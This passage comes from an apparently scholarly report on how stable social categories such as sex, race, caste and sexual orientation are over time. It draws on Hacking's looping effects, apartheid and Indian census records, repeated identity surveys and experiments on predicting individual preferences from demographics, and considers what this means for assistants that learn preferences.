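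However, Sentence B also seemed to him to be true of high-functioning autism. Nobody could have an autism diagnosis before 1943, when the psychiatrist Leo Kanner introduced it for children. Some of the children who received it later acquired social skills and learned to live with their need for order, and their example changed the concept of autism. Undiagnosed adults could then read about them and think, "That's me!" So a looping effect can occur even when the condition is real and existed before it was named.

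The distinction helps clarify the argument between Boswell and Halperin. Boswell's later, looser definition of gay people concerns the kind of fact in sentence A, while Halperin was mainly writing about B. Hacking, following Foucault, held that the homosexual as a kind of person did not exist in ancient Athens. A realist can agree with him and still believe that some Athenians desired only men. The two might still disagree about when being homosexual became a way to be a person, but they could look for evidence in diaries, court records and accounts of places like the molly houses.

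Both sentences matter for a system that learns preferences, because they support different predictions. An autistic adult in 1950 may have wanted every day to follow the same order just as much as one in 2000. But only the one in 2000 could want to join an organisation run by autistic people, or object to a charity that spoke of curing them. The underlying condition helps predict the first preference, while the others depend on a way of life that did not exist in 1950.

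### Dogs, marijuana and women refugees

Hacking once argued that looping separates the human sciences from the natural ones. He wrote in 1999 that the targets of natural science stay still while those of social science are "on the move". Cooper objected that classification changes plants and animals too. Growers keep marijuana in attics and wardrobes because the law classifies it as an illegal drug, and this changes how the plants look. Breeders select animals that judges have named "Best in Show", which has changed how sheep and pigs look.

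Khalidi's example is the dog. About 15,000 years ago, people began to pick out the tamer wolves, perhaps without thinking much about it, and over many generations they bred even tamer animals. Dogs became better at communicating with humans than their ancestors had been. People then needed new categories, such as "golden retriever", for the animals they had bred. Classification had changed the animals, and those changes had led to new classifications, without any dog needing to know that it had been classified.

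Hacking's answer to cases like these is that doctors vaccinate against tuberculosis because they classify the bacillus as harmful, but "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words". Khalidi replies that words alone do not change people either, since a diagnosis has no effect on anyone until people act on it. The people classified do not have to understand the category, as Hacking himself admitted with the example of women refugees. Women who speak no English may take on the characteristics that officials associate with "women refugees" because of how those officials treat them.

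Ortiz Bautista (2017) defends Hacking in *Making Up People and Styles of Scientific Reasoning*, pointing out that patients with multiple personality did more than react to treatment. They used the experts' vocabulary of "alters" and "switching" to explain their own experiences, and they founded self-help groups. Allen, in *Kind Behaving Badly*, also argues that human loops differ from others, partly because acting intentionally requires some way of classifying what one is doing, though not necessarily in words. Both seem right that people can take over a classification or fight it in ways that dogs cannot, but this difference in how loops work gives no reason to think that human categories are less real than dog breeds.

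By 2007 Hacking no longer defended the contrast between "natural kinds" and "human kinds". He had come to think that neither was a clear enough class for anyone to say whether the two were distinct. Cooper makes a point that is more useful to an engineer. She argues that if categories of people do change faster than others, that makes them less useful for prediction but not unreal.

### When a reaction is not a loop

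People often react to a label without its meaning changing. In *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, Tsou (2025) accuses Hacking of confusing people's reactions to a label with changes in what it means. A diagnosis of depression will change how a patient feels and behaves, but doctors may still recognise depression by the same signs afterwards. Tsou argues that a loop occurs only if a significant number of the people classified change in the same way, and the change forces a revision of the category's criteria or its stereotype. Researchers need to investigate case by case whether this has happened.

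Tsou thinks that categories with a biological basis can stay stable however people react to them. His clearest examples are medical. Down syndrome involves an extra twenty-first chromosome. Infants with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder of metabolism, do well on a diet low in phenylalanine, though they are too young to know their diagnosis. He also includes introversion and schizophrenia, but concedes that the biological evidence on schizophrenia is more controversial.

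Ortiz Bautista answers that a stable biological part does not make the whole category stable. Even if excess dopamine activity causes the voices that many people with schizophrenia hear, what the voices are like varies between countries. In a study by the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann and colleagues, patients in the United States were more likely to report violent commands, while those in India and Ghana were more likely to describe rich relationships with their voices. Ortiz Bautista's other example is homosexuality, which psychiatrists once classified as an illness. They stopped largely because people organised to contest the diagnosis, and not because of any discovery about its biology.

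These two positions are compatible because they suit different predictions. A doctor choosing a drug may need only the mechanism that Tsou describes. An assistant that talks to a patient about the voices needs to know how that patient understands them, and a brain scan would be little help with that.

### Old categories that people keep in place

Hacking admitted that multiple personality was an easy case. It appeared and faded within a few decades, so it was tempting to say that somebody had made it up. He left sex, gender and race out of his main study because in some form they have "been with us always", and ideas about them are far more entrenched than any science. We therefore cannot assume that these categories will fade as multiple personality did.

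Hacking did sketch how an empire might construct peoples that last. The staircase at Persepolis, the ancient Persian capital, shows twenty-three subject peoples bringing tribute. He imagined officials grouping the inhabitants by language, region, allegiance and appearance to make administration easier. Some of these groups would not have existed as peoples before. Tax collectors and recruiting officers would then have reinforced the divisions by using them, and in time the inhabitants would have come to identify themselves by them, at least for some purposes. Revolts could also strengthen the categories, since rebels have to organise as a people.

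Mallon, in *The Construction of Human Kinds*, offers a general theory of such cases. When nearly everyone in a society shares a picture of a certain kind of person, that picture creates an entrenched social role, which shapes how people in the category behave. Suppose everyone in a town believes that widows should wear black and not remarry. Relatives, employers and priests will treat widows accordingly, most widows will comply, and a stranger who learns that a woman is a widow can reasonably guess that she wears black. Each widow in black then reinforces the belief, and this feedback keeps the category stable. Hacking noticed the same feedback in prisons and mental hospitals, where he says people conform to expectations because "the easiest thing to do is to behave as you are supposed to".

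Philosophers compare such categories to biological species, whose members share a cluster of features because interbreeding and a common environment keep those features together. Mallon claims that a social role can also hold such a cluster together. Tsou, in *Social Construction, HPC Kinds, and the Projectability of Human Categories*, disagrees, holding that only biological mechanisms make a category of people reliably predictive. He lists policemen, liberals and widows among the categories that rest on convention alone. But knowing that someone is a liberal gives good evidence of how they will vote, even without a biological theory. Tsou's doubt has more force over longer periods, because conventions, unlike chromosomes, can be dropped by a society within a generation.

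Stabilising feedback can also hide its own effects. If widows wear black because everyone expects it, an observer could easily conclude that they prefer black. Laimann (2020) warns in *Capricious Kinds* that categories held steady by feedback pose their own problems for knowledge, so a category's stability does not prove that an observer has understood its cause.

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, shows how a constructed category could span centuries without its members having much in common. She defines genders and races as social positions. On her account, a woman is someone who is systematically subordinated, economically, legally or in some other way, and who is marked out for this treatment by bodily features taken as evidence of a female role in reproduction. A man is someone systematically privileged on the basis of features taken as evidence of a male role. Women in China in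 the 1790s, Brazil in the 1890s and the United States in the 1990s were oppressed in very different ways, but they all fit the definition. Bach (2012), in *Gender Is a Natural Kind with a Historical Essence*, compares this to the category of gifts. A car, a lamp and a frozen steak can all be gifts, because a thing is a gift by virtue of its role in an exchange.

Haslanger wrote the definition to serve feminist politics, and it has odd results outside that purpose. A woman whom nobody subordinated would not count as a woman, though Haslanger doubts that such women exist. If women were equal everywhere, there would be no women left. Bach thinks the definition also makes the category too thin, since by Haslanger's standard of objectivity even the items on her desk form an objective type. He proposes that genders are more like species, with a shared history as their essence. Both theories show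 that someone can deny that biology makes the social category "woman" and still hold that the category is real, though neither settles how an assistant should address anybody.

Even if race has no biological basis, the effects of acting as if there were races persist. Haslanger opens her paper with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's statement that "there are no races", by which he meant that nothing in the world could do everything people ask of the concept. But Mallon suggests that race in the United States may consist partly in the material effects of past social practices. For example, the grandchildren of Black buyers whom lenders refused may have inherited less, whatever anyone now believes about race.

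It also doesn't follow that a person can choose a race. New Books Network's *Ron Mallon, "The Construction of Human Kinds"* illustrates this with Rachel Dolezal, a woman born to white parents who considers herself black. If someone's race depends partly on how other people treat them and on their family's history, their own decision isn't enough to determine it. A common mistake is to assume that because society made a category, each individual can unmake it.

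### Sex and attraction

Sex is the strongest candidate for a category that nobody constructed. Biologists usually define it by reproductive cells, with females producing large ones (eggs) and males producing small ones (sperm). That difference is far older than humans and exists in most animals. Human reproduction has depended on it in every society, whatever the society's ideas about gender.

More ambitious definitions have problems. Bach describes biological essentialism as the view that a woman, in all times and places, is anyone with XX chromosomes and female reproductive organs, and that these features cause her typically feminine behaviour. But some women have XY chromosomes, and others have had their womb and ovaries removed. A defender can fairly answer that unusual cases do not abolish the distinction between the sexes, just as dusk does not abolish the distinction between day and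 night. The claim about behaviour is much weaker. Aristotle and the Roman-era physician Galen explained differences between men's and women's behaviour by differences in body heat, and they were wrong. Critics also object that essentialism makes women's social position seem inevitable and therefore justified.

Haslanger, in *Future Genders?*, calls gender the social meaning of a person's sex. This distinction allows a system to treat sex and gender differently. A user's sex can matter a great deal to a question about pregnancy or prostate cancer, and it will still matter after social norms change. Any link between a user's sex and whether they would enjoy a film about football depends largely on social meanings that a society can change.

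The case for treating sexual attraction as stable starts with the fact that desire can stay the same while the words for it change. A man may desire men for years before he calls himself gay, as J. R. Ackerley presumably did before a friend taught him the term. He may later drop the word, or move to a country that has a different one, and still desire men. On this view, people often change their label without any change in desire, and a system that inferred one from the other would be mistaken.

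This seems right about many people, but it doesn't rule out that attraction itself changes for others. A system can't easily tell the difference because it observes only what people write, click and tick, usually using the labels of their own time, and has no direct access to desire. Even lifelong attraction doesn't determine how someone lives. A man attracted to men might marry, enter a monastery or lead a double life, depending on where and when he was born. Hacking similarly noted that if scientists found a fixed genetic cause of autism, it would still not determine how autistic people live.

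An assistant has a moral reason to treat a user's attraction as fixed, in the sense that it should not try to change it. An assistant that regarded orientation as merely a label might try to argue a user out of it as if it were an opinion, much like the psychiatrists who offered cures in Boswell's time. Even if every category of orientation is constructed, that would not justify trying.

### Five categories compared

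The four meanings of "stable" give different results for each category. The judgements in this table are rough, and those about membership and prediction depend on evidence from surveys and experiments.

| Category | Do the same people stay in it? | Do the list and rules stay the same? | Does it keep predicting the same preferences? | Does it apply in all eras? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Almost always, in the biological sense | Largely in biology; less so in law | Useful for some medical needs, doubtful for tastes | The strongest candidate |
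| Gender | Most people do, some do not | No, as the hijras of South Asia show | Only while the norms last | Perhaps, on a definition as abstract as Haslanger's |
| Race | Usually, within one society | No | While social roles and past injustices keep their effects | Sorting people into "us" and "them" is ancient; races based on colour seem to be modern |
| Sexual orientation | Attraction may outlast the label | No | Good for partners, weak for most other things | Attraction probably does; the modern identity does not |
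| Religion | Often for life, but people convert | Varies, as believers split and dispute who belongs | Good for rules that believers follow, weaker beyond them | Worship is ancient; "a religion" as something each person has may not be |

How stable race seems can depend heavily on how specifically the categories are defined. Hacking thought that racial classification in a broad sense had always existed, because every society has had outsiders. But one scholar he cites dates the first division of humanity by skin colour to 1684, and the doctrine that there are exactly five races became fixed only in the 1790s, after the German anatomist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach had measured sixty skulls. The categories in a drop-down list of races come much more from eighteenth-century classifications than from ancient ones.

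Sex is a more stable category than religion, because people can leave a religion and hardly anyone's biological sex changes. Yet an assistant planning a dinner would learn more from a guest's religion. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill asked how much the members of a category share beyond its defining feature. He thought that horses share endless other properties, while white things share only their whiteness. He expected the races and the sexes to turn out to be more like white things, and he said that Christians have nothing in common but their faith. But a value-learning system can learn a great deal about people's values from their faith, because it includes beliefs about what to eat, whom to marry and how to spend a Sunday.

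Some social categories are stable because they depend on a more stable feature. Roth describes the philosopher Ásta's view, from her book *Categories We Live By*, that people place someone in a social category when they think the person has a certain underlying property. For example, people treat a man as a pensioner because they think he has reached a certain age. As long as the link between the property and the category holds, the category will seem as stable as the property. A government can change that link by law, for example by raising the pension age.

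### Could an assistant take part in a loop?

Hacking's experts were psychiatrists, but a value-learning system could fill several roles in his framework. The recorded label is a classification, users are the people classified, and the company that runs the assistant is an institution. The statistical associations the model has learned between a label and people's choices take the place of expert knowledge. They need not be accurate, since Hacking counted even "ghastly mistakes" as knowledge if people acted on them. Engineers and the model would share the role of expert. Engineers decide which categories to record, and the model applies them in conversation, where many users will take its answers as advice.

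Filling those places creates a loop only if three further conditions are met. The system must treat people differently because of the category, since a label that never affects an answer has little power to change anyone. By Tsou's standard, many users must then change in the same direction. Finally, the category, or what the system has learned about it, must change in response. Without that last step, the system may still influence people, but it will keep using an outdated picture of them, which freezes the category instead of creating a loop. Users don't need to know about the label at any stage, if Khalidi is right about the women refugees.

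In an invented example, an assistant has labelled 100 users as Hindu, and 70 of them usually choose vegetarian recipes. It starts to suggest only vegetarian recipes to all of them. Of the 30 who used to choose meat, 10 go along with the suggestions, 10 ignore them, and 10 are annoyed enough to delete the label from their profiles. Of the 90 people who still have the label, 80 now choose vegetarian recipes. In the data engineers use to retrain the model, the label will therefore predict vegetarian choices 89% of the time, up from 70%. The category has become a better predictor only because the assistant changed some people's habits and drove others out of the category.

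An assistant might do this more effectively than the psychiatrists did. A patient in the 1980s could see a believer in multiple personality or the sceptic in Ontario, and the rivalry between them affected what became of the diagnosis. Millions of users of one assistant get their suggestions from the same model, so they are more likely to change in the same direction. But they also have families, temples and friends, which probably influence what they eat much more than a recipe suggestion does.

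Engineers can run a comparison that Hacking could not, since he had no way to observe the 1970s without the diagnosis. They can hide the label from the assistant for a random half of the labeled users and compare the two groups some months later, counting everyone who had the label at the start, including those who have since deleted it. If vegetarian choices rise only among users whose label the assistant could see, the assistant caused the rise.

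## What official records and repeated surveys show about change

Several governments have written social identity categories into law and treated each person's place in them as permanent. Their records are good evidence of how category boundaries move, and repeated surveys of the same people show who stays inside them. No government has hidden a category from a random half of its citizens to test how the label affects them.

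### Race by decree in South Africa

The Population Registration Act of 1950 required the South African state to assign a race to every citizen. Erasmus recounts in *Negotiating racial boundaries* that the Act began with three groups: "White", "Native" and "Coloured", the last made up largely of people of mixed ancestry. Officials took the original entries from the 1951 census returns, according to Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999). In 1959 the government divided "Coloured" into seven subgroups, including Malay, Griqua, Chinese and Indian. Other apartheid laws used the classification to decide where people could live, which schools they could attend and whom they could marry.

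The scheme depended on each person having one unmistakable race, but nobody had a scientific definition of any race. The board that heard disputes at first ruled out descent as a criterion, presumably because nearly all white South Africans had some African ancestry. It relied instead on appearance and on "general acceptance", meaning the race that neighbours and colleagues took a person to be. Officials studied people's profiles and felt their earlobes. In the "pencil test", they pushed a pencil into someone's hair and watched whether it stayed there when the person bent down. Acceptance could change when someone moved house or married, and the classification could change with it. The jazz musician Vic Wilkinson, whose father was coloured and whose mother was white, had changed official race five times by the age of fifty.

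Bowker and Star report that about 100,000 people applied for racial reclassification in apartheid South Africa and that the authorities approved few of them. In 1984, 795 people officially changed race, 518 of them from coloured to white, in a country of roughly 30 million. The register made race look almost perfectly stable because it recorded only the changes that officials approved. Under the looser rules before apartheid, some 50,000 people disappeared from the coloured rolls between 1911 and 1921, many of them presumably because they had begun to live as white. To avoid exposing lighter relatives who lived as white, darker family members would look into a shop window rather than greet them in the street, and so became known as "window lookers".

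Being classified as coloured could also create further evidence for the classification. An appeal took fourteen months on average, and during that time a child classified as coloured could not attend a white school. If the parents chose a coloured school, the board could later treat the enrolment as proof that the child was coloured. One Cape Town family avoided this by having a daughter study by correspondence for eight years, until they won their appeal.

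Judges were more generous than the board. Erasmus examined 38 published appeals from 1956 to 1974 about which race a person belonged to, and individuals won 28. Published cases set precedents, so they may not be typical. The government disliked some of the rulings, and parliament kept changing the law, with at least ten amending acts, many of them retrospective. The state had to keep redefining the categories to hold people in them. By the late 1960s, according to *The Book of Life* (2014), the official test of race had moved from community acceptance to descent, which officials determined from the state's own records. This made an entry much harder to challenge, since the evidence for it was an older entry.

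Parliament repealed the Act in 1991, but its categories stayed in use. The Employment Equity Act of 1998 uses "Africans, Coloureds and Indians" to define who should benefit from affirmative action, because apartheid had held those groups back. If the new government had removed every racial label, the inherited poverty would have remained, and nobody could have measured whether it was shrinking.

### Caste in the census of British India

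British officials counted Indians by caste from the first general census, in 1871–72, until 1931. For the 1901 census the commissioner, Herbert Risley, told his staff to rank the castes by social standing. Caste associations responded by petitioning for a higher rank or a grander name. The petitions that reached the Bengal office for the 1911 census reportedly weighed more than 50 kilograms in total. L. Middleton, who ran the 1921 census in Punjab, complained that the government's passion for labels and pigeonholes had crystallised the caste system.

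Some historians agree with Middleton. Bernard Cohn argued in a 1987 essay that the census taught educated Indians to see their own society as a set of objects to list and compare. Nicholas Dirks, in *Castes of Mind* (2001), accepts that caste is older than British rule. But he argues that Indians had also identified themselves by temple, village, region and loyalty to a king, and that colonial rule grouped all these identities under caste.

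Other historians think the British mostly recorded what they found. Norbert Peabody (2001) points out that officials in the kingdom of Marwar were already counting households by caste in the seventeenth century, and Sumit Guha (2003) describes other precolonial counts. Priya Moorjani and colleagues (2013) used DNA, which census officials could not have influenced, to estimate that Indian populations mixed widely until about 1,900 years ago, after which marriage outside the group became rare.

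The two sides are partly talking about different things. Groups that marry among themselves are ancient in India, so the census cannot have created them. But a single ranked list for a whole province was new, and so were many of the associations that organised to move up it. The petitions are good evidence that people reacted to the list, but people probably would not have written them unless they already cared about rank.

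Official categories can also make group membership less stable. From 1901, a law in Punjab restricted who could buy farmland, favouring "agricultural tribes" that the government had listed. Guilhem Cassan (2015) compared census counts over time and found that people had moved into the listed castes. The law had given some people a reason to change caste, at least on paper. The same could happen with any profile field that gives people an advantage.

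Independent India stopped counting most castes, but in 2025 its government announced that the next census would count them all. The count could show which groups still need help, as supporters want, and also make caste matter more, as opponents expect.

### Definitions that are still moving

In March 2024 the US government revised the categories that federal agencies use for race and ethnicity. The old standard asked about Hispanic origin and race separately. The new one combines them in one question with seven categories, lets people tick as many as apply, and adds "Middle Eastern or North African", a group that the old standard counted as white. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) gives estimates from 3.1 to 5.2 million, depending on how researchers use ancestry, race and language to define the group. Several million people could therefore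 stop being recorded as white without any change in how they see themselves.

Even a change in how clerks process answers can have a large effect on the counts. The census recorded 9 million Americans as multiracial in 2010 and 33.8 million in 2020. Paul Starr and Christina Pao (2024) attribute most of the rise to a new procedure for coding the origins that people wrote in.

The new list may never appear on a census form. In September 2026, Hansi Lo Wang's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* reported a proposal to stop asking about race altogether. Mandapat notes in *Counting Race* (2025) that Americans disagree about whether the government should ask. The Federation of American Scientists warns in *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) that health officials would have less information. Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate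 census questions on race* argues that Native Americans would lose rights and funding.

Governments have also been redefining sex. President Trump's January 2025 executive order calls sex an "immutable biological classification as either male or female". It defines a female as someone who belongs, at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell, and directs agencies to apply this definition to passports and other documents. In April 2025, in a case brought by the campaign group For Women Scotland, the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 means biological sex. The court said it was not defining "woman" for other purposes. The Act still protects transgender people from discrimination for gender reassignment.

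Both decisions treat a person's sex as permanent, yet both changed the official category of some living people. An American transgender woman whose old passport was marked "F" could be issued a new one marked "M". In Britain, a transgender woman with a gender recognition certificate can have a birth certificate that records her as female, but the Equality Act treats her as a man, so no single entry under "sex" would be correct for all her dealings with the state. A British government review by the sociologist Alice Sullivan (2025) recommended that public bodies ask about biological sex and gender identity in separate questions, which at least makes clear what each answer means.

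### How often people change their answers

Four large studies have compared the same people's answers at different times. *America's Churning Races* (Liebler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2014) linked the 2000 and 2010 US censuses person by person, giving two sets of answers about race and Hispanic origin for 162 million people. *Sexual Orientation Identity Mobility in the United Kingdom* (Hu and Denier) used a household panel in which 22,673 people reported their sexual identity twice. *Population Trends and Individual Fluidity of Sexual Identity Among Stockholm County Residents* (Zhang, Tynelius and colleagues, 2024) used answers from 2010, 2014 and 2021. *Gender, Heteronormative Attitudes, and Sexual Identity Stability and Change* (Campbell and Silva, 2025) used an Australian panel that asked about sexual identity in 2012, 2016 and 2020.

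| Source | What people reported | Period | Share whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liebler and colleagues (US) | Race and Hispanic origin | 2000 to 2010 | 6.1% |
| Hu and Denier (UK) | Sexual identity | About six years | 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues (Stockholm) | Sexual identity | 2010 to 2021 | 15.7% at least once |
| Campbell and Silva (Australia) | Sexual identity | 2012 to 2016, then 2016 to 2020 | 3.2%, then 4.1% |

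Rates of change differed greatly between groups. In the US censuses, non-Hispanic people who had ticked only white, only black or only Asian mostly did so again. American Indians, Pacific Islanders and people who had ticked several races changed their answers much more often. Hispanic people were consistent about being Hispanic but not about their race. Many regard "Hispanic" as their race, but the race question had no such box, so they may have had little attachment to the box they ticked. In many groups, about as many people joined as left, so the totals reflected little of this movement.

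In the UK panel, 3.3% of people who had called themselves heterosexual gave a different answer six years later, compared with 16.1% of gay and lesbian people, 56.8% of bisexual people and 85.4% of those who had chosen "other". Most of the bisexual people who changed their answer switched to "heterosexual". The youngest and oldest adults were more likely to change their answer than those in between, and ethnic minorities were about three times as likely to do so as white people.

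The changes Hu and Denier count include moves to or from "prefer not to say", which are not changes of identity. About half of the moves out of "heterosexual" were to that answer. Campbell and Silva treat it as missing, which probably helps to explain their lower rates of change. In their data, about 98% of straight answers and 93% of gay or lesbian answers stayed the same.

In an article that Magdalene republished as *Study: Sexual Identity Is More Fluid Than Previously Thought* (2024), the Stockholm study's lead author, Willi Zhang, reports that 7% of heterosexual people, 36% of homosexual people and 52% of bisexual people changed how they identified. Because heterosexual people are by far the largest group, these rates would produce a total of only about 8%, not 15.7%. The rest presumably comes from people who had ticked "none of the above" in 2010, and from differences between the samples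 behind the two sets of figures. The paper also reports that between 45.8% and 50.6% of people who identified as bisexual in 2021 had called themselves heterosexual in 2010. This is a different measure from the 52%, which is the share of the earlier bisexual group who changed at some point.

Recorded sex hardly changes in the UK panel. In *Understanding associations between sexual identity change and the mental health*, Muraleetharan and Saunders found fewer than ten people with inconsistent answers in a sample of about 25,000. But the survey offered only "male" and "female" as answers and did not ask about gender identity, so it could not detect most of the changes that matter to transgender and non-binary people.

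Orientation looks far steadier when a system infers it from the sex of a user's partner instead of relying on self-reports, but mainly because this method leaves so much out. Hu and Denier found that the partner's sex had switched for only 0.1% of people. A bisexual woman married to a man would count as heterosexual throughout, and a single person would have no category.

### Mistakes that look like change

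Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that people give the wrong one 3.2% of the time, because they misread it, tick the wrong box or let a relative fill in the form. Nobody's true category changes. The two reports will disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

P(reports differ) = 2 × 0.032 × (1 − 0.032) ≈ 0.062

About 6.2% of people would appear to have changed, which is almost exactly what the US censuses and the UK panel recorded.

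The US Census Bureau has evidence that this is a real problem, because it reinterviews a sample of households soon after each census. Liebler and colleagues report that 4% of people gave a different race in the 1990 reinterviews, 8% in 2000 and 6% in 2010, so answers varied about as much over a short period as they did over a decade. Not all of that variation is necessarily error. In an American study of adolescents, 12% reported one race at school and another at home. Some of them may have misread a form, but others may have seen themselves differently in the two places.

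Reporting errors distort estimates of change most for small groups. Suppose 300 of 10,000 people truly belong to a minority category, and the error rate is the same 3.2%. In the first survey, 290 of the 300 report the category correctly, and 310 of the other 9,700 report it by mistake. In the second survey, nearly all of those 310 give their true answer. About 52% of the people who first reported the minority category therefore seem to leave it, while only 3.3% of everyone else seem to change category. These figures are close to the 56.8% and 3.3% that Hu and Denier found for bisexual and heterosexual people.

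However, random error cannot be the whole explanation. Gay men and lesbians are also a small group, and only 16.1% of them changed, so bisexual people must either change more often or find the question harder to answer consistently. In the UK, changes of identity also tended to accompany changes of partner, which would not happen if they were random errors. In Stockholm, the share of the same group of people who identified as bisexual rose from 1.1% in 2010 to 1.6% in 2021. If people made mistakes at a constant rate, each survey would contain about the same number of errors in each direction, and the share would stay roughly the same.

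A third survey helps researchers separate error from change. With only two, they know what share of people gave different answers, but not how much of that difference comes from mistakes and how much from real change. With three, they can also compare the first answers with the third. Real changes build up over time and mistakes do not, so if the first and third answers disagree more often than the first and second, some people have really changed.

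In the simplest model, each answer is wrong with probability e, and each person really changes between one survey and the next with probability c, whichever category they are in. If D₁₂ is the share whose first and second answers differ, and D₁₃ the share whose first and third differ, then

1 − 2D₁₂ = (1 − 2e)² × (1 − 2c)

1 − 2D₁₃ = (1 − 2e)² × (1 − 2c)²

Dividing the second line by the first gives 1 − 2c, where c is the rate of real change. If D₁₂ and D₁₃ are both 6.2%, nobody has changed and the error rate is 3.2%. If D₁₂ is 6.2% but D₁₃ is 10%, about 4.3% of people really change between one survey and the next, and about 1% of answers are wrong.

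Real data require a more complicated model because people are far more likely to leave some categories than others. The method also assumes that mistakes are independent. Someone who misunderstands the word "heterosexual" in the same way every time will be put in the same wrong category each time and so appear perfectly stable.

More surveys help only if researchers use the pattern of each person's answers. If they just count everyone who ever changed, a third survey adds another chance for a mistake to be counted as a change. At an error rate of 3.2%, errors alone would lead about 9.3% of people to give at least one inconsistent answer in three surveys, up from 6.2% in two. The Stockholm figure of 15.7% is a count of this kind, so it isn't directly comparable with the UK's 6.6%. But two surveys miss anyone who changes and then changes back. Muraleetharan and Saunders could identify people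 with multiple changes only among young adults, because the UK panel had asked older people just twice.

A single new answer is hard for an assistant to interpret. If a user who has always ticked "straight" ticks "bisexual" once, it could be a slip, an experiment or a lasting change. The assistant has good reason to respect the latest answer immediately when addressing the user, but less reason to revise everything it predicts about them.

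### When the same category predicts something new

What a social category predicts can reverse even when its members and boundaries stay the same. In the 1956 US presidential election, according to Gallup, 61% of women and 55% of men voted for the Republican Dwight Eisenhower. In the 1980 exit polls, about 47% of women and 55% of men chose the Republican Ronald Reagan, and women have been less likely than men to vote Republican in presidential elections ever since. Hardly anyone changed sex in those years, so that can't explain the reversal. A system that learned in 1956 that women were more likely than men to vote Republican would have been wrong for more than four decades.

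The same reversal took place in other rich countries. In *The Developmental Theory of the Gender Gap* (2000), Ronald Inglehart and Pippa Norris analysed surveys from more than sixty countries between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s. In the decades after the Second World War, women in Western democracies tended to vote further to the right than men. By the 1990s, women in many advanced industrial societies had moved to the left of men, though women in postcommunist and developing countries had not. The new gap was clearest among younger people, and older women were often still more conservative than men their age. Inglehart and Norris connect the shift to women's entry into paid work and higher education, the decline of religion and changing beliefs about sex roles.

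So how women's votes differed from men's depended on the decade, the country and the voter's age. Sex was never a strong predictor. In 1956 the gap was only six percentage points, and most women and most men voted the same way. An engineer could reasonably have left sex out of the model, and would then have had nothing to correct when the gap reversed.

A category can also become a better or worse predictor of a preference when that preference is linked to who joins or leaves the category. Patrick Egan's *Identity as Dependent Variable* (2020) tested whether people's politics can shape their identities, using a survey that followed the same Americans over four years. For small but significant shares of people, politics at the start predicted later changes in identity. Liberals and Democrats were more likely to move towards identities common on their side, such as having no religion or being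 gay, lesbian or bisexual, and conservatives and Republicans were more likely to move the other way. Egan found this kind of switching in ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and class.

Because Egan measured politics first, a person's later identity cannot have caused their earlier politics. Something else might have caused both, such as a move to a liberal city. Some people may also have felt the same attractions all along and admitted them only after making friends they could tell. Which explanation is right matters little for prediction, because in each case the people who join a category differ politically from those who leave.

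A small amount of switching can make a category look more informative. Suppose that 1,000 people identify as bisexual and 700 of them vote Democratic. Over four years, 30 Republican voters drop the label and 60 Democratic voters adopt it. Now 760 out of 1,030 vote Democratic, or about 74% instead of 70%, although nobody has changed their vote. In a model, bisexual people would appear to have become more left-wing. Liebler and colleagues describe the same effect with education, where a well-educated person's move from group A to group B may raise B's average and lower A's without any change in anyone's education.

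Campbell and Silva found a similar pattern in Australia, using attitudes measured the year before each question about identity. Among women who were not straight, those who believed more strongly in conventional family life, for example that marriage should never end, were more likely to call themselves straight four years later. Among men who were not straight, this belief made no clear difference, but opposition to equal rights for gay couples did. Most people who changed to "straight" had previously identified as bisexual, "other" or unsure, and very few as gay or lesbian. A system that used sexual identity to predict these people's views on marriage would be relying on a label that those views had helped to shape.

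## What experiments show about predicting preferences from a category

A social category can be stable and still be of little use for predicting one member's preferences. In most experiments that compare predictions made with and without people's categories, including the categories barely improves predictions about individuals, though it helps more with predicting averages across many people. A few of a person's own earlier choices usually improve predictions about that person much more.

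### How large a group shift is

Yifan Wang and colleagues, whose study of offensive text introduced demographic conditioning earlier, treat each judgment as the sum of a shared baseline, a group shift and an individual remainder. Suppose that 30% of all readers find a certain joke offensive, so the baseline is 0.30. In one country 40% do, so that country's group shift is +0.10. Any single reader either is offended (1) or isn't (0), and the remainder makes up the difference:

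offended reader: 1 = 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.60

other reader: 0 = 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.40

The remainders average zero across the country, because 40% of readers have a remainder of +0.60 and 60% have one of −0.40. But each reader's remainder is at least four times the size of the group shift.

The researchers took three datasets in which many people had rated the same texts and estimated how much of the real disagreement among raters such shifts explain.

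| Dataset | Ratings per text | Categories tested | Most that any one category explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | 33 | Region, country, age, gender, socio-economic status | 6.2% |
| DICES | 81 | Gender, race, age, education | 1.7% |
| POPQUORN | 9 | Gender, race, age, education | 2.6% |

Overall, two raters gave the same verdict on a text 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset. Belonging to the same group changed this rate by at most 3.1 percentage points.

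If liking for spicy food varied along a bell curve and the difference between two equally large groups accounted for 6% of the variation, about 60% of the group that likes it more would be above the overall average, compared with about 40% of the other group. A system that used only the category to guess whether someone was above average would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

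### Why averages reveal what individuals hide

Yifan Wang and colleagues then tested whether language models could use this information. They gave nine models written instructions and trained four models on the ratings. Each model predicted raters' verdicts from the text alone, then from the text and the rater's demographic profile, and then with an added instruction to reason about how such a reader might take the text.

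The profile made almost no difference to predictions of individual verdicts. The models that worked from instructions scored 58.7% without it, 58.9% with it and 58.8% with the added reasoning, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The trained models did slightly worse with the profile. The profile helped more when the researchers averaged the predictions and compared them with each group's average verdict. For the models that worked from instructions, it reduced the squared error from 0.263 to 0.230 for group averages, and from 0.191 to 0.132 for the average of everyone who had rated a text.

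The spicy-food example illustrates the earlier point that averaging shrinks individual remainders but not a shared shift. If tastes have a variance of 1 and the category explains 0.06 of it, a typical group shift is √0.06, or about 0.24, and a typical individual remainder is √0.94, or about 0.97. The shift is therefore about a quarter the size of the remainder in one person. Averaging over 100 members of the group cuts the typical remainder to 0.97/√100, or about 0.10, but leaves the shift at 0.24. The shift is then about two and a half times the size of the remainder, although we know no more than before about any of the 100 people.

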